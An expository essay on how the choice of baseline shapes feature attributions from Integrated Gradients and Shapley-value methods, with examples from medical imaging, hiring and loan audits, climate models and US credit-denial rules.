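With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x'_i) in Integrated Gradients is 0 − 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels always score zero.

Two blank baseline images can both give a model output of zero and still produce opposite attributions. Suppose an image has two pixels, a mark with brightness m and a background with brightness b, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the model computes b(1 − m). For a black mark on a white background, the output is 1. An all-black baseline has an output of 0 and differs from the image only in the background, so the background scores 1 and the mark 0. An all-white baseline also has an output of 0 but differs only in the mark, so the mark scores 1 and the background 0.

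Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed the same thing in a large network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the attribution for a killer whale failed to highlight the black parts of the whale. When the baseline was a different color, the method ignored pixels of that color instead, even inside the main object. They also describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, a baseline of zeros would give it no importance, although that level would be fatal.

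Sturmfels and colleagues tried several replacements. One was the image that differs as much as possible from the original at every pixel, which avoids the zero scores but carries a lot of information about the original. A blurred baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, though averaging over many noisy images reduces this. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how far the network's output fell. Noise and samples of the training data did well, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They did not declare any baseline the best.

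Some researchers think the zero score is correct. If the baseline stands for absence, a feature at its baseline value is absent and shouldn't get credit. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of a function with the term −4.52x₈ and an input where x₈ is 0. The term adds nothing to the output, so the paper counts any score other than zero as an error and criticizes mean baselines for giving x₈ a large one. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what the term contributes to the sum. But if x₈ is usually well above zero, its value of zero helps explain why the output is higher than usual. A zero is therefore different from missing information, just as a blood sugar reading of zero is different from having no reading.

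### A healthy version of the same scan

A disease may itself consist of something missing. Doctors diagnose swallowing disorders with manometry, which measures pressure in the gullet, and in some disorders the normal pressure is absent. A collapsed lung can appear on an X-ray as a dark area where lung tissue should be. In such cases, a black baseline may resemble the disease.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) therefore require a baseline to be a plausible medical image close to the patient's own scan, as well as to produce a neutral output. In practice this means a healthy version of that scan. No such image exists, so they generated one in two ways. One program compressed the scan into a short code, adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the patient was healthy, and turned the code back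 into an image. The other, a diffusion model, added noise to the scan and then removed it while steering the result towards a healthy image.

They tested these baselines with Integrated Gradients on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays of collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans showing tumours. All came with outlines of the diseased area. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

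| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all zeros) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White (all ones) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Mean of all healthy scans | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| One random healthy scan | 83% | 94% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version, compression | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Generated healthy version, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

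Two further measures compared each attribution map with the outline pixel by pixel. On the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better, the compression method scored 0.32 for manometry, against 0.19 for black and 0.21 for the mean healthy scan. Its mean squared error was 0.042, only slightly below the 0.045 for black. On chest X-rays, the gains were small, and the white and blurred baselines did about as well as the generated ones. The generated X-rays were also less convincing. On a distance measure based on the classifier's internal features, diseased X-rays were 414 from healthy ones, and the generated versions were still 348 or 388 away.

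The results fit the black-pixel problem only in part. Black did much better than white on brain scans, where tumours mostly appear bright, and white did slightly better on chest X-rays, where the disease can be dark. But black also beat white on manometry, where missing pressure is dark too, so the baseline's colour can't be the whole explanation. A healthy baseline isn't enough either, since the mean healthy scan did much worse than a black image on brain scans. Geiger and colleagues think that generic healthy scans fail because they differ from the patient's scan in ways unrelated to the disease.

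They also prove that if the baseline is a perfect healthy version of the scan, identical except where the disease caused the prediction, all of the attribution falls on the disease. The proof uses the same factor that hides black pixels under a black baseline, which gives a score of zero to every part of the scan that matches the baseline. A healthy baseline therefore also hides what it matches, but that is the patient's normal anatomy, which the doctor wants to ignore.

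Even with the best baseline, at least 60% of the attribution fell outside the outline. It isn't clear how much of this is a fault, because the outlines show where the disease is, not what the classifier used. If a classifier relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate attribution would score badly on these measures.

### The many absences problem

The requirement that a baseline represent absence does not specify what should be absent. In manometry, a black image represents the absence of pressure, whereas a healthy image represents the absence of disease and does show pressure. Philosophers have met a similar difficulty in ordinary explanations.

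Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, begin with milk that goes off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen or a trained monkey had put it back, yet nobody explains the sour milk by the Queen's failure to do that. Lewis was willing to count all such absences as causes and say that most of them aren't worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues think it is simpler not to count the irrelevant ones as causes.

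Their solution extends Lipton's Difference Condition so that an explanation can cite something missing from the history of the fact if it is present in the history of the foil. When Daisy's houseplant dies because she didn't water it, the foil is a living plant in a home that Daisy looks after without outside help. There, Daisy waters the plant and her neighbours don't, so only her omission explains the death.

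A small model illustrates this for attributions. Let c be 1 if Clover puts the milk away and q be 1 if the Queen does, and let the output be (1 − c)(1 − q), which is 1 if the milk goes off. In fact neither did, so the input is (0, 0) and the output is 1.

- From the baseline (0, 0), both score zero, because the baseline is identical to the input.
- From (1, 0), where Clover puts the milk away, Clover scores 1 and the Queen 0.
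- From (0, 1), the Queen scores 1 and Clover 0.
- From (1, 1), they score 1/2 each. With a hundred people in the model instead of two, each would score 1/100.

We can't blame anyone for an omission by using an all-zero baseline, since the baseline contains the same omissions. To blame Clover, we need a baseline in which Clover acts and the Queen doesn't, which is the foil people have in mind when they complain about the milk.

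Sundararajan and colleagues might reply that a baseline with near-zero output frees the scores from any particular comparison, but this is true only of their total, and the way the total is divided still depends on the baseline. In the forest-fire model, the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have an output of 0 but give three different attributions. Their second requirement, that the baseline contain no signal, would presumably select (0, 0), but only if oxygen counts as signal. The forest rangers would say that oxygen is part of the background. Hentschel accepts the point about contrasts and states the question as why the model made this prediction "rather than a neutral prediction".

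Neutral baselines therefore already assume a contrast, but they can still be useful because people often rely on a default foil. Lavelle and colleagues note that "Why did he die?" usually makes sense on its own because the obvious alternative is that he went on living as before. "Why are we staying alive?" has no such default. Lewis thought it true, though not worth saying, that the absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive. Lavelle and colleagues hold that this is true only in special circumstances, such as when other people are dying from the gas and we aren't immune to it. A black image may be a good default for finding bright objects in photographs, but it is much less obvious what default people would share for a loan application.

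### What a shared convention can do

A defender of neutral baselines can accept all this and still argue that auditors should agree on a default. The reviewer and the lawyer each picked the applicant whose comparison suited them, and a rule fixed in advance would have prevented that. It would also let an auditor compare two versions of a model knowing that a change of baseline hadn't affected the scores. Hentschel claims that deriving the baseline from a standard question removes much of the analyst's discretion.

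For audits and regulatory records that need a single baseline, Hentschel suggests choosing, from the inputs with a neutral output, the one closest to the average input. Suppose a regulator applies this rule to the loan model, with the threshold of 9 as the neutral output. If the average applicant is at (2, 2), the closest neutral point is (3.2, 2.6). Relative to that baseline, the rejected applicant at (3, 2) scores −0.4 for income and −0.6 for savings. Both count against the applicant, which is not the answer either side wanted.

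Some discretion remains because "closest" depends on the units. If the bank records savings in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the closest neutral point has an income of about 3.5 and savings of about 2.0 in the original units. Income then scores −0.99 and savings −0.01, which makes income look like almost the only problem. The rule would also have to specify the units and the group of applicants to average over.

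A convention can also be applied consistently and still affect models differently. A hospital that used black baselines for all its scans would find bright tumours more easily than dark areas of collapsed lung, and it couldn't tell this from the scores alone. *OperatorSHAP* advises reporting the baseline along with the attribution, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. Publishing the convention also carries a risk, since a developer who knows the baseline in advance knows that any feature set to its baseline value will score zero.

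## The view that a baseline should represent normal cases

An analyst who doubts that any input is truly empty can compare the applicant with the cases the model usually handles. A bank already has thousands of past applications, and using them as the reference distribution avoids having to decide what zero means. This approach also fits the observation by psychologists and philosophers that people tend to look for causes by comparing what happened with what normally happens.

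### Explaining departures from the norm

The view that causes are relative to a normal or default state has roots in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller made the related observation that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to change something exceptional that led up to it, rather than something routine.

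Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, distinguishes a variable's default value from its deviant values. The default is the value we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and usually only deviant values seem to need explaining. Defaults can change with the theory. In everyday biology, a person stays alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist, who knows how much the body must do to stay alive, might treat death as the default. Defaults can also change with the starting point. In the story of Lazarus, who has already died, the default is that he stays dead.

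Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, formalized this idea by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. Roughly, c can count as a cause of e only if some situation with neither c nor e is at least as normal as what actually happened. If several factors meet this condition, the best cause is the one with the most normal alternative. In the forest fire example, the theory agrees with the rangers that the best cause is lightning, because a forest with oxygen and no lightning is ordinary, while lightning in a forest without oxygen would be bizarre.

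"Normal" can mean common or permitted, and an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss separates these meanings. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both groups do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has nothing to write down an important message with. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem, and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did.

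This attribution problem has the same form as the fire, because the trouble arises only if both people take a pen. With a baseline in which the professor obeys the rule, the professor scores 1 and the assistant 0, which matches what participants said. A reference distribution of past mornings would not give that result. If professors had taken pens as often as assistants, the two scores would be equal.

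Halpern and Hitchcock let the ranking of normality reflect frequencies, rules, or a mixture. They warn that confusing frequencies with rules can do harm, as when schools made left-handed children write with their right hands because most people did. A dataset contains only frequencies, so an analyst who takes the baseline from the data has already chosen frequency as the meaning of "normal".

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

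SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley value that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, explains why an output differs from the model's average output over the data. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics find this comparison more intuitive than one with a single baseline, which can be arbitrary.

When the baseline is an average, unusual values get more credit. Suppose a model adds two features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second is 2 in 20%. The output at (2, 2) is 0.9 above average. The first feature gets 0.1 of this and the second gets 0.8, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think it makes sense, because the value farther from its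 mean moved the output farther from the output's mean.

People who agree on averaging over the data still disagree about how to do it. At each step of the calculation, some features have their actual values and the analyst has to fill in the rest. With independent sampling, the analyst draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. With conditional sampling, the analyst draws them only from cases that share the known values. For a set S of known features, the value that goes into the Shapley formula is therefore one of these:

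independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the features of real people rarely are.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show how large the difference can be with a small example of a company hiring movers. The only features are whether an applicant is male and whether they lift well. One possible model hires all men, and another hires only men who lift well.

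| Applicant | Share of applicants | Model that hires all men | Model that hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, weak lifter | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, weak lifter | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The model that hires all men outputs 1 for a man who lifts well. Its average output is 0.9, so his attribution scores must add up to 0.1.

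With conditional sampling, learning that he lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Learning his sex afterwards adds nothing. If his sex is learned first, it accounts for the whole 0.1 increase and lifting adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 0.05.

With independent sampling, the analyst still draws his sex from the full pool of applicants after fixing that he lifts well, so the expected output stays at 0.9. Whichever feature is added first, sex adds 0.1 and lifting adds nothing, so the scores for sex and lifting are (0.10, 0).

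So conditional sampling credits a feature that the model ignores, as the averaging version did with the diabetes data. An auditor might not know which kind of sampling was used. According to Janzing and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but approximated it with independent sampling, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop them, because they think SHAP should have been defined with independent sampling.

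### Seeing a value and setting it

They argue that conditional sampling treats setting a feature's value as if it were observing that value. We learn something about an applicant's sex when we see that the applicant lifts well, but not when we set the lifting feature to "good", because we could do that for anybody. In Judea Pearl's notation, E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y among cases where X₁ happens to equal x₁, while E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average when somebody sets X₁ to x₁. To find out how a feature affects an output, we need the second average, which we get for a model's inputs by sampling independently.

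Janzing and colleagues ask about the model's calculation, so they can change one feature alone even when the features go together in the world. The model's output depends only on the form, and anyone can edit the sex recorded on a form without changing the applicant's sex.

They also tested both kinds of sampling on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and independent sampling was more accurate. The conceptual argument is stronger than this result, which is weak evidence because the models were linear and the correct answer was each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Independent sampling gives that score for a linear model by definition.

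David Lewis had made much the same distinction in philosophy. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) criticized theories that define causes through regularities, which he thought tend to confuse a cause with a side effect of the real cause. He proposed that one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A barometer's reading, for example, depends on the air pressure. Low readings tend to come before storms, but changing the reading would not prevent a storm.

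The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis has to rule out backtracking to get this result. Backtracking would mean reasoning that if the barometer had read high, the pressure would have been high, and so there would have been no storm. Lewis holds the past fixed until about the moment of the change, so the pressure is still low and the storm still comes. Conditional sampling permits backtracking. In the model that hires all men, lifting gets its 0.05 only because good lifting is evidence of being male.

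Lewis's work lends less support to the normality view as a whole. He set aside the habit of singling out abnormal causes, which he called "invidious discrimination", because he wanted an account of all the causes. He also judged what would have happened by the situations most similar to the actual one, whereas independent sampling averages over both small and large changes.

### What conditional sampling can catch

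Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional sampling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Independent sampling often produces inputs outside the data manifold, which is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy. In a census data example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), a composite input can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". A model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them could be almost anything.

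Frye and colleagues tested how much this matters with 10,000 artificial cases of 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to pick out these odd cases with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an odd case should therefore give its five highest scores to the first five features. With independent sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds failed at the highest. Conditional sampling failed far less often. Independent sampling creates new odd cases when it mixes an ordinary case of zeros with an ordinary case of ones.

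Their other experiment is closer to an auditor's concerns. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex feature. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its overall score for sex was zero with independent sampling, but conditional sampling gave similar scores for both networks. The network hardly needs the sex column because another column contains values such as "husband". The zero is correct for that one input, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence of equal treatment.

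Conditional scores therefore measure something like a model's reliance on the information in a feature, wherever that information comes from. This is useful for finding proxies, but Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional scores come to describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. The scores then describe the data more than any particular model. Frye and colleagues checked their result on survey data about drug use, with a model that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. Its conditional scores agreed with those from training 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the ten features.

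The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If no other case shares any of an applicant's exact values, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the applicant. Every feature then gets the same score, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out. In their diabetes data, a tiny amount of noise made all the scores identical. Frye and colleagues avoid this by training further models to estimate the averages, though Taufiq and colleagues say one such model is harder to train than the model it is meant to explain.

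### The woman who lifts well

For the model that hires only men who lift well, the average output is 0.5, so the scores for the same man must add up to 0.5. Conditional sampling gives about 0.03 to being male and 0.47 to lifting, while independent sampling gives 0.05 and 0.45. Both methods make being male look almost irrelevant, even though the model never hires a woman.

Merrick and Taly prove that independent-sampling scores are a weighted average of the scores from single baselines, which shows where the 0.05 comes from.

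| Baseline | Weight | Score for being male | Score for lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, weak lifter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, weak lifter | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Being male gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. Being male gets little because nine out of ten applicants are men, and it makes no difference in a comparison with another man.

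An auditor looking for discrimination needs the baseline in the bottom row, the woman who lifts well. She differs from the hired man only in her sex, and the model rejects her. From that baseline, being male scores 1 and lifting scores 0. But she has a weight of zero, so averaging over the data leaves her out however many past applicants the analyst includes. If the company had a reputation for turning women away, strong women might have stopped applying, in which case its past conduct would have affected which cases count as normal.

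Giving all four kinds of applicant equal weight raises the score for being male to 0.375, the same as the score for lifting. But Merrick and Taly warn that when features have many possible values, equal weighting can let irrelevant cases dominate the comparison.

Halpern and Hitchcock's theory gives a similar result if normal means frequent. Most applicants are men, so the alternative in which the applicant is a woman is less normal than what actually happened, and being male doesn't count as a cause of the hiring. But the theory also allows an auditor to argue that under a rule of equal treatment a female applicant is as normal as a male one, in which case being male does count. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to defend such choices with reasons, as a lawyer would have to in court.

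A fair model would hire anyone who lifts well. It gives the same outputs as the discriminating model for every kind of applicant in the data, because the two disagree only about women who lift well and the data include none. Conditional sampling depends only on outputs for cases like those in the data, so it gives both models the same scores. Independent sampling gives (0, 0.5) for the fair model and (0.05, 0.45) for the discriminating model, because it combines the weak-lifting woman's sex with the hired man's lifting, which creates an input representing a woman who lifts well.

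### Inputs outside the training data

A defender of conditional sampling will reply that the model's output for this woman means very little, because the model wasn't trained on anyone like her and neural networks are notoriously unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". Developers can also exploit how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues describe work by Slack and others in 2020 on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones, so methods that used unrealistic composites gave the sensitive feature no credit.

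This is a good objection to using never-married husbands, but a weaker one to using the woman who lifts well. She could apply tomorrow, and the company would act on the model's number even though it might be a poor guide to her ability. The comparison also needs no composites, because she and the hired man differ in only one feature. If a developer rigged the model to treat unfamiliar applicants fairly, the rigging would also get her hired, so the audit would be right about her. The same rigging could make an audit that used never-married husbands misleading, because they can't exist and the model's results for them wouldn't show how it treats ordinary applicants.

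The objection does limit what the auditor can conclude. Since the data contain no women who lift well, the fair model and the discriminating one are equally accurate on the data, and training could have produced either. The auditor can report that this model would reject a woman who lifts well, but not that it learned to do so from past decisions about such women. With a real model and hundreds of features, the auditor would also want to test many plausible examples of such women, in case one output was a fluke.

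Taufiq and colleagues offer a compromise. They set the known features, as Janzing and colleagues do, but discard any resulting input that falls outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

If Z covers only realistic inputs, a developer can no longer hide a bias by changing the outputs for unrealistic ones. But in the hiring example, the earlier problem returns if Z contains only the three kinds of applicant in the data. The model that hires all men gets (0.05, 0.05), as it did with conditional sampling. The model that hires only men who lift well gets (0, 0.5), so being male now gets a score of zero.

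Taufiq and colleagues allow Z to be any region where the model's behaviour is relevant to the explanation, so it doesn't have to match the data. An auditor could include the woman who lifts well in Z and exclude the never-married husband. That would restore the 0.05 for being male, but the auditor would still have to choose her as the baseline to get the score of 1.

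## The view that the question asked should set the baseline

An auditor chooses the woman who lifts well as the baseline to find out whether the company would have hired this man if he had been a woman. She is neither an empty input nor a typical applicant. Some researchers think the question asked should determine every baseline, and that no baseline is correct in itself. They say that when someone asks why the model produced one output rather than another, the baseline should be a case, or a group of cases, that received the other output.

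Merrick and Taly complain that attribution software treats the reference distribution as an implementation detail. They want the person who will receive the explanation to choose it deliberately. Suppose a grading program gives a student's work a B+. The student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the work should be compared only with submissions that did.

### Averages of single comparisons

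Their argument rests on a result about Shapley values. For any fixed reference distribution D, a feature's score is the average of the scores it would get from each baseline r separately:

s_i(x; D) = E_{r∼D}[ s_i(x; r) ]

With a reference distribution, v(S) is an average of outputs, one for each baseline. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of differences between these values, with fixed weights, so averaging before applying the formula gives the same result as averaging afterwards.

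For example, suppose a model multiplies income by savings. The applicant is at (3, 2), so the output is 6, and two baselines at (1, 0) and (1, 4) each have half the weight. Against (1, 0), income scores 2 and savings 4. Against (1, 4), income scores 6 and savings −4. The averages are 4 for income and 0 for savings, because the two savings scores cancel out. Applying the Shapley formula directly to the averaged outputs gives the same result.

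Several well-known versions of the Shapley value are therefore the same calculation with different weights on the baselines. One weights baselines by how often they occur in the data, another draws each feature's value separately, and another gives every possible value equal weight. Merrick and Taly conclude that each version explains the output in contrast to a different distribution of baselines. Conditional sampling is an exception because it can credit a feature that the model ignores, which no average of single-baseline scores can do.

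### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly turn this into a three-step procedure. The first step, "formulate," is to ask a contrastive question that picks out the baselines. In a dataset of bicycle rentals, for example, they noticed two hours that differed only in time of day and temperature but had very different predictions. Someone might ask why the model predicted more rentals for one hour than for the other. If the other hour is the baseline, the features the two hours share must score zero, so the answer will involve only time of day and temperature.

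The next step, approximating, is needed because a question such as "why not an A−?" can pick out thousands of baselines, and a model with many features has too many orders to try. The analyst draws a sample of baselines and calculates the scores from each one, if necessary with a sample of orders too. To explain is then to summarize all these sets of scores. The usual summary is the average, which has a 95% confidence interval of

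average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the sampled scores) / √N

where N is the number of baselines in the sample. An analyst could also show a few representative comparisons, or sort the comparisons into groups. Merrick and Taly advise checking the variance at the very least before relying on an average.

They tried the procedure on three models, each an ensemble of decision trees with five features. One uses data from the lender Lending Club to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. It gave a borrower with a high income an estimate of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. Here, a positive score means the feature raised the estimate and so counted against the borrower.

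| Baselines | Average estimate | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts come first in both rows. But a borrower who saw only the first row would think that their credit score, income and debts had nothing to do with the rejection. These three features account for 0.07 of the extra 0.09 to be explained in the second comparison. The first row is also a poor answer to the borrower's question because at least four in five of its baselines were rejections too. The lender in this exercise accepts only 15% or 20% of applications (Merrick and Taly give both figures).

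The zero for the debt-to-income ratio is an average of opposite effects. When Merrick and Taly sorted the baselines into five groups, the ratio raised the borrower's estimated risk by 0.04 relative to a safer group, whose average estimate was 0.10, and lowered it by 0.06 relative to a riskier group, whose average was 0.22.

The bicycle model shows this on a larger scale. It predicted 210 rentals for 9pm on a day in May 2012, against an average prediction of 151. The hour scored only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, even though it had the largest absolute score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The hour scored +140 against a group of baselines that averaged 28 rentals, presumably in the middle of the night, and −247 against a group that averaged 375, presumably at rush hour.

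More data would not have fixed this. With a sample of 100 baselines, the average score for the hour was −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. The official software for this method warns users who supply more than 100. With the whole test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. That makes 3 a more reliable estimate of the average, but it still describes the hour's effect poorly because the individual scores vary so much. The width of the first interval implies that they had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals.

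The third model estimates the chance that a person earns more than $50,000. Merrick and Taly picked a highly educated person whose estimate was surprisingly low, about 0.06. They calculated the scores from baselines across the data and used a standard algorithm to sort the comparisons into five groups with similar scores.

| Share of baselines | Average estimate | Capital gains | Education | Marital status | Relationship |
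|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

More than half of the baselines had estimates about as low as this person's, so comparisons with them explain almost nothing and dilute the effects found against the other baselines. Capital gains make a very large difference against one small group, but over 90% of people in the data have none, so averaging shrinks the effect to −0.03. Giving equal weight to every possible value causes the opposite problem, because almost every baseline then has some capital gains. Capital gains score −0.79, and no other feature scores more than 0.04 in either direction. Education raises the estimate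 against one group and lowers it a great deal against another, perhaps because people in the second group have even more education than this person.

The groups help identify which questions are worth asking, but they don't replace the questions, because the algorithm groups baselines with similar scores and somebody still has to examine each group to see who is in it. Merrick and Taly also chose the number five arbitrarily. Of the three studies, only the one on loans started from a stated contrast. None tested whether the people affected found the contrastive answers more useful, so the evidence that the answers differ is much stronger than the evidence that one is more relevant than another.

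### One temperature map, four questions

The same thing happens in climate science, where the baselines have obvious meanings. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. The network takes a 10,512-point map of one year's temperatures and estimates that year's global average temperature without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022, the output was 15.4°C. They attributed this one output using four baselines.

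| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Where the scores were large |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | the northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |

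The first row is about why the Earth isn't at freezing point, a question few climate scientists would ask. Roughly, the answer is that the tropics are warm. The second row is about global warming so far, and the third is about why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025. The Himalayas matter a lot for the second question and little for the first, so a scientist who wanted to know about warming but left the baseline at zero would have looked in the wrong places.

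Mamalakis and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and an approximation of the Shapley value, which gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. Here, the choice of question affected the maps far more than the choice of method. They attribute the agreement between methods to the simple network and nearly linear task, and the methods could easily disagree on other models.

A difference from the baseline wasn't enough to produce a high score. The simulated 2025 map looked very different from the 2022 map because it had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the pattern scored low, apparently because the network had learned to ignore it.

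With other models, the choice of baseline can change which inputs look important. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. Its three variables trace a path around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. The researchers trained a network to forecast the variables a short time ahead and explained its forecasts with Integrated Gradients. With the average state as the baseline, the variables looked about equally important on both wings. With the same network but an extreme state at the far edge of the left wing as the baseline, they looked unimportant near that state and increasingly important towards the right wing. Higgs and colleagues warn that an "important" variable may simply be the one that differs most from the baseline.

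They also tried baselines close to each state they wanted to explain. The scores then resembled the plain gradient, which makes sense because the question was now how the forecast would respond to small, realistic changes.

A routine step in preparing the data can change the question. Some attribution methods have a built-in baseline of zero. In the original Lorenz-63 coordinates, zero is a state that the system never visits. But researchers often standardize their data first by subtracting the average from every value, which makes zero the average state. This changes the comparison, probably without the analyst thinking about baselines.

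### Tumour slides and the opposite class

Mamalakis and colleagues limit their advice to models that predict a quantity. For models that sort inputs into classes, they think one uninformative baseline should be enough, because the classes already supply the alternatives. The loan dispute is a counterexample, because the bank's reviewer and the applicant's lawyer agreed on the alternative and still got different scores.

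Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, also disagree, at least for microscope slides of tissue. The classifiers they study divide each slide into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. A baseline of zeros might have an unintended meaning for the classifier, the average patch leans towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. To explain why a classifier found a tumour, they therefore use patches from 30 slides without tumours as the baseline. That comparison is close to the one a pathologist would want.

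Their experiments don't show that this kind of baseline works better, though. To compare their own method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, with several others, they started from patches of the opposite class and added the slide's highest-scoring patches first. A method did better if the classifier recognized the tumour sooner. On breast cancer slides with one of the two classifiers, the new method scored 0.950 for accuracy and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.891. Every method that needed a baseline used the same one, so the baseline can't explain this gap. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893, so having a sensible baseline gave ordinary Integrated Gradients no advantage over it on this test.

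"The opposite class" is also ambiguous when there are more than two classes. One of their datasets has three types of kidney cancer. A doctor who asks why the model chose the first type may want it compared with the second, the third, or healthy tissue, and each comparison requires different patches.

### Credit denials in the United States

American lenders have faced a version of this choice for years. Under Regulation B, a federal rule on credit, a lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers how to select those reasons when the lender uses a scoring system.

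The comment doesn't require any one method, but it describes two that are acceptable. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either.

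These two methods can disagree. Take the linear loan model again, with 2 points for each unit of income, 1 for each unit of savings, and a passing mark of 9. The applicant at (3, 2) has 6 points for income and 2 for savings. Suppose that people who only just pass average 6.2 points for income and 3.0 for savings, because many of them offset modest incomes with savings. Compared with them, the applicant is 0.2 points short on income and 1.0 short on savings, so savings is the main reason for the denial. Suppose also that all applicants average 7.2 points for income and 2.2 for savings. Compared with that average, the applicant is 1.2 points short on income and 0.2 short on savings, so the main reason is income.

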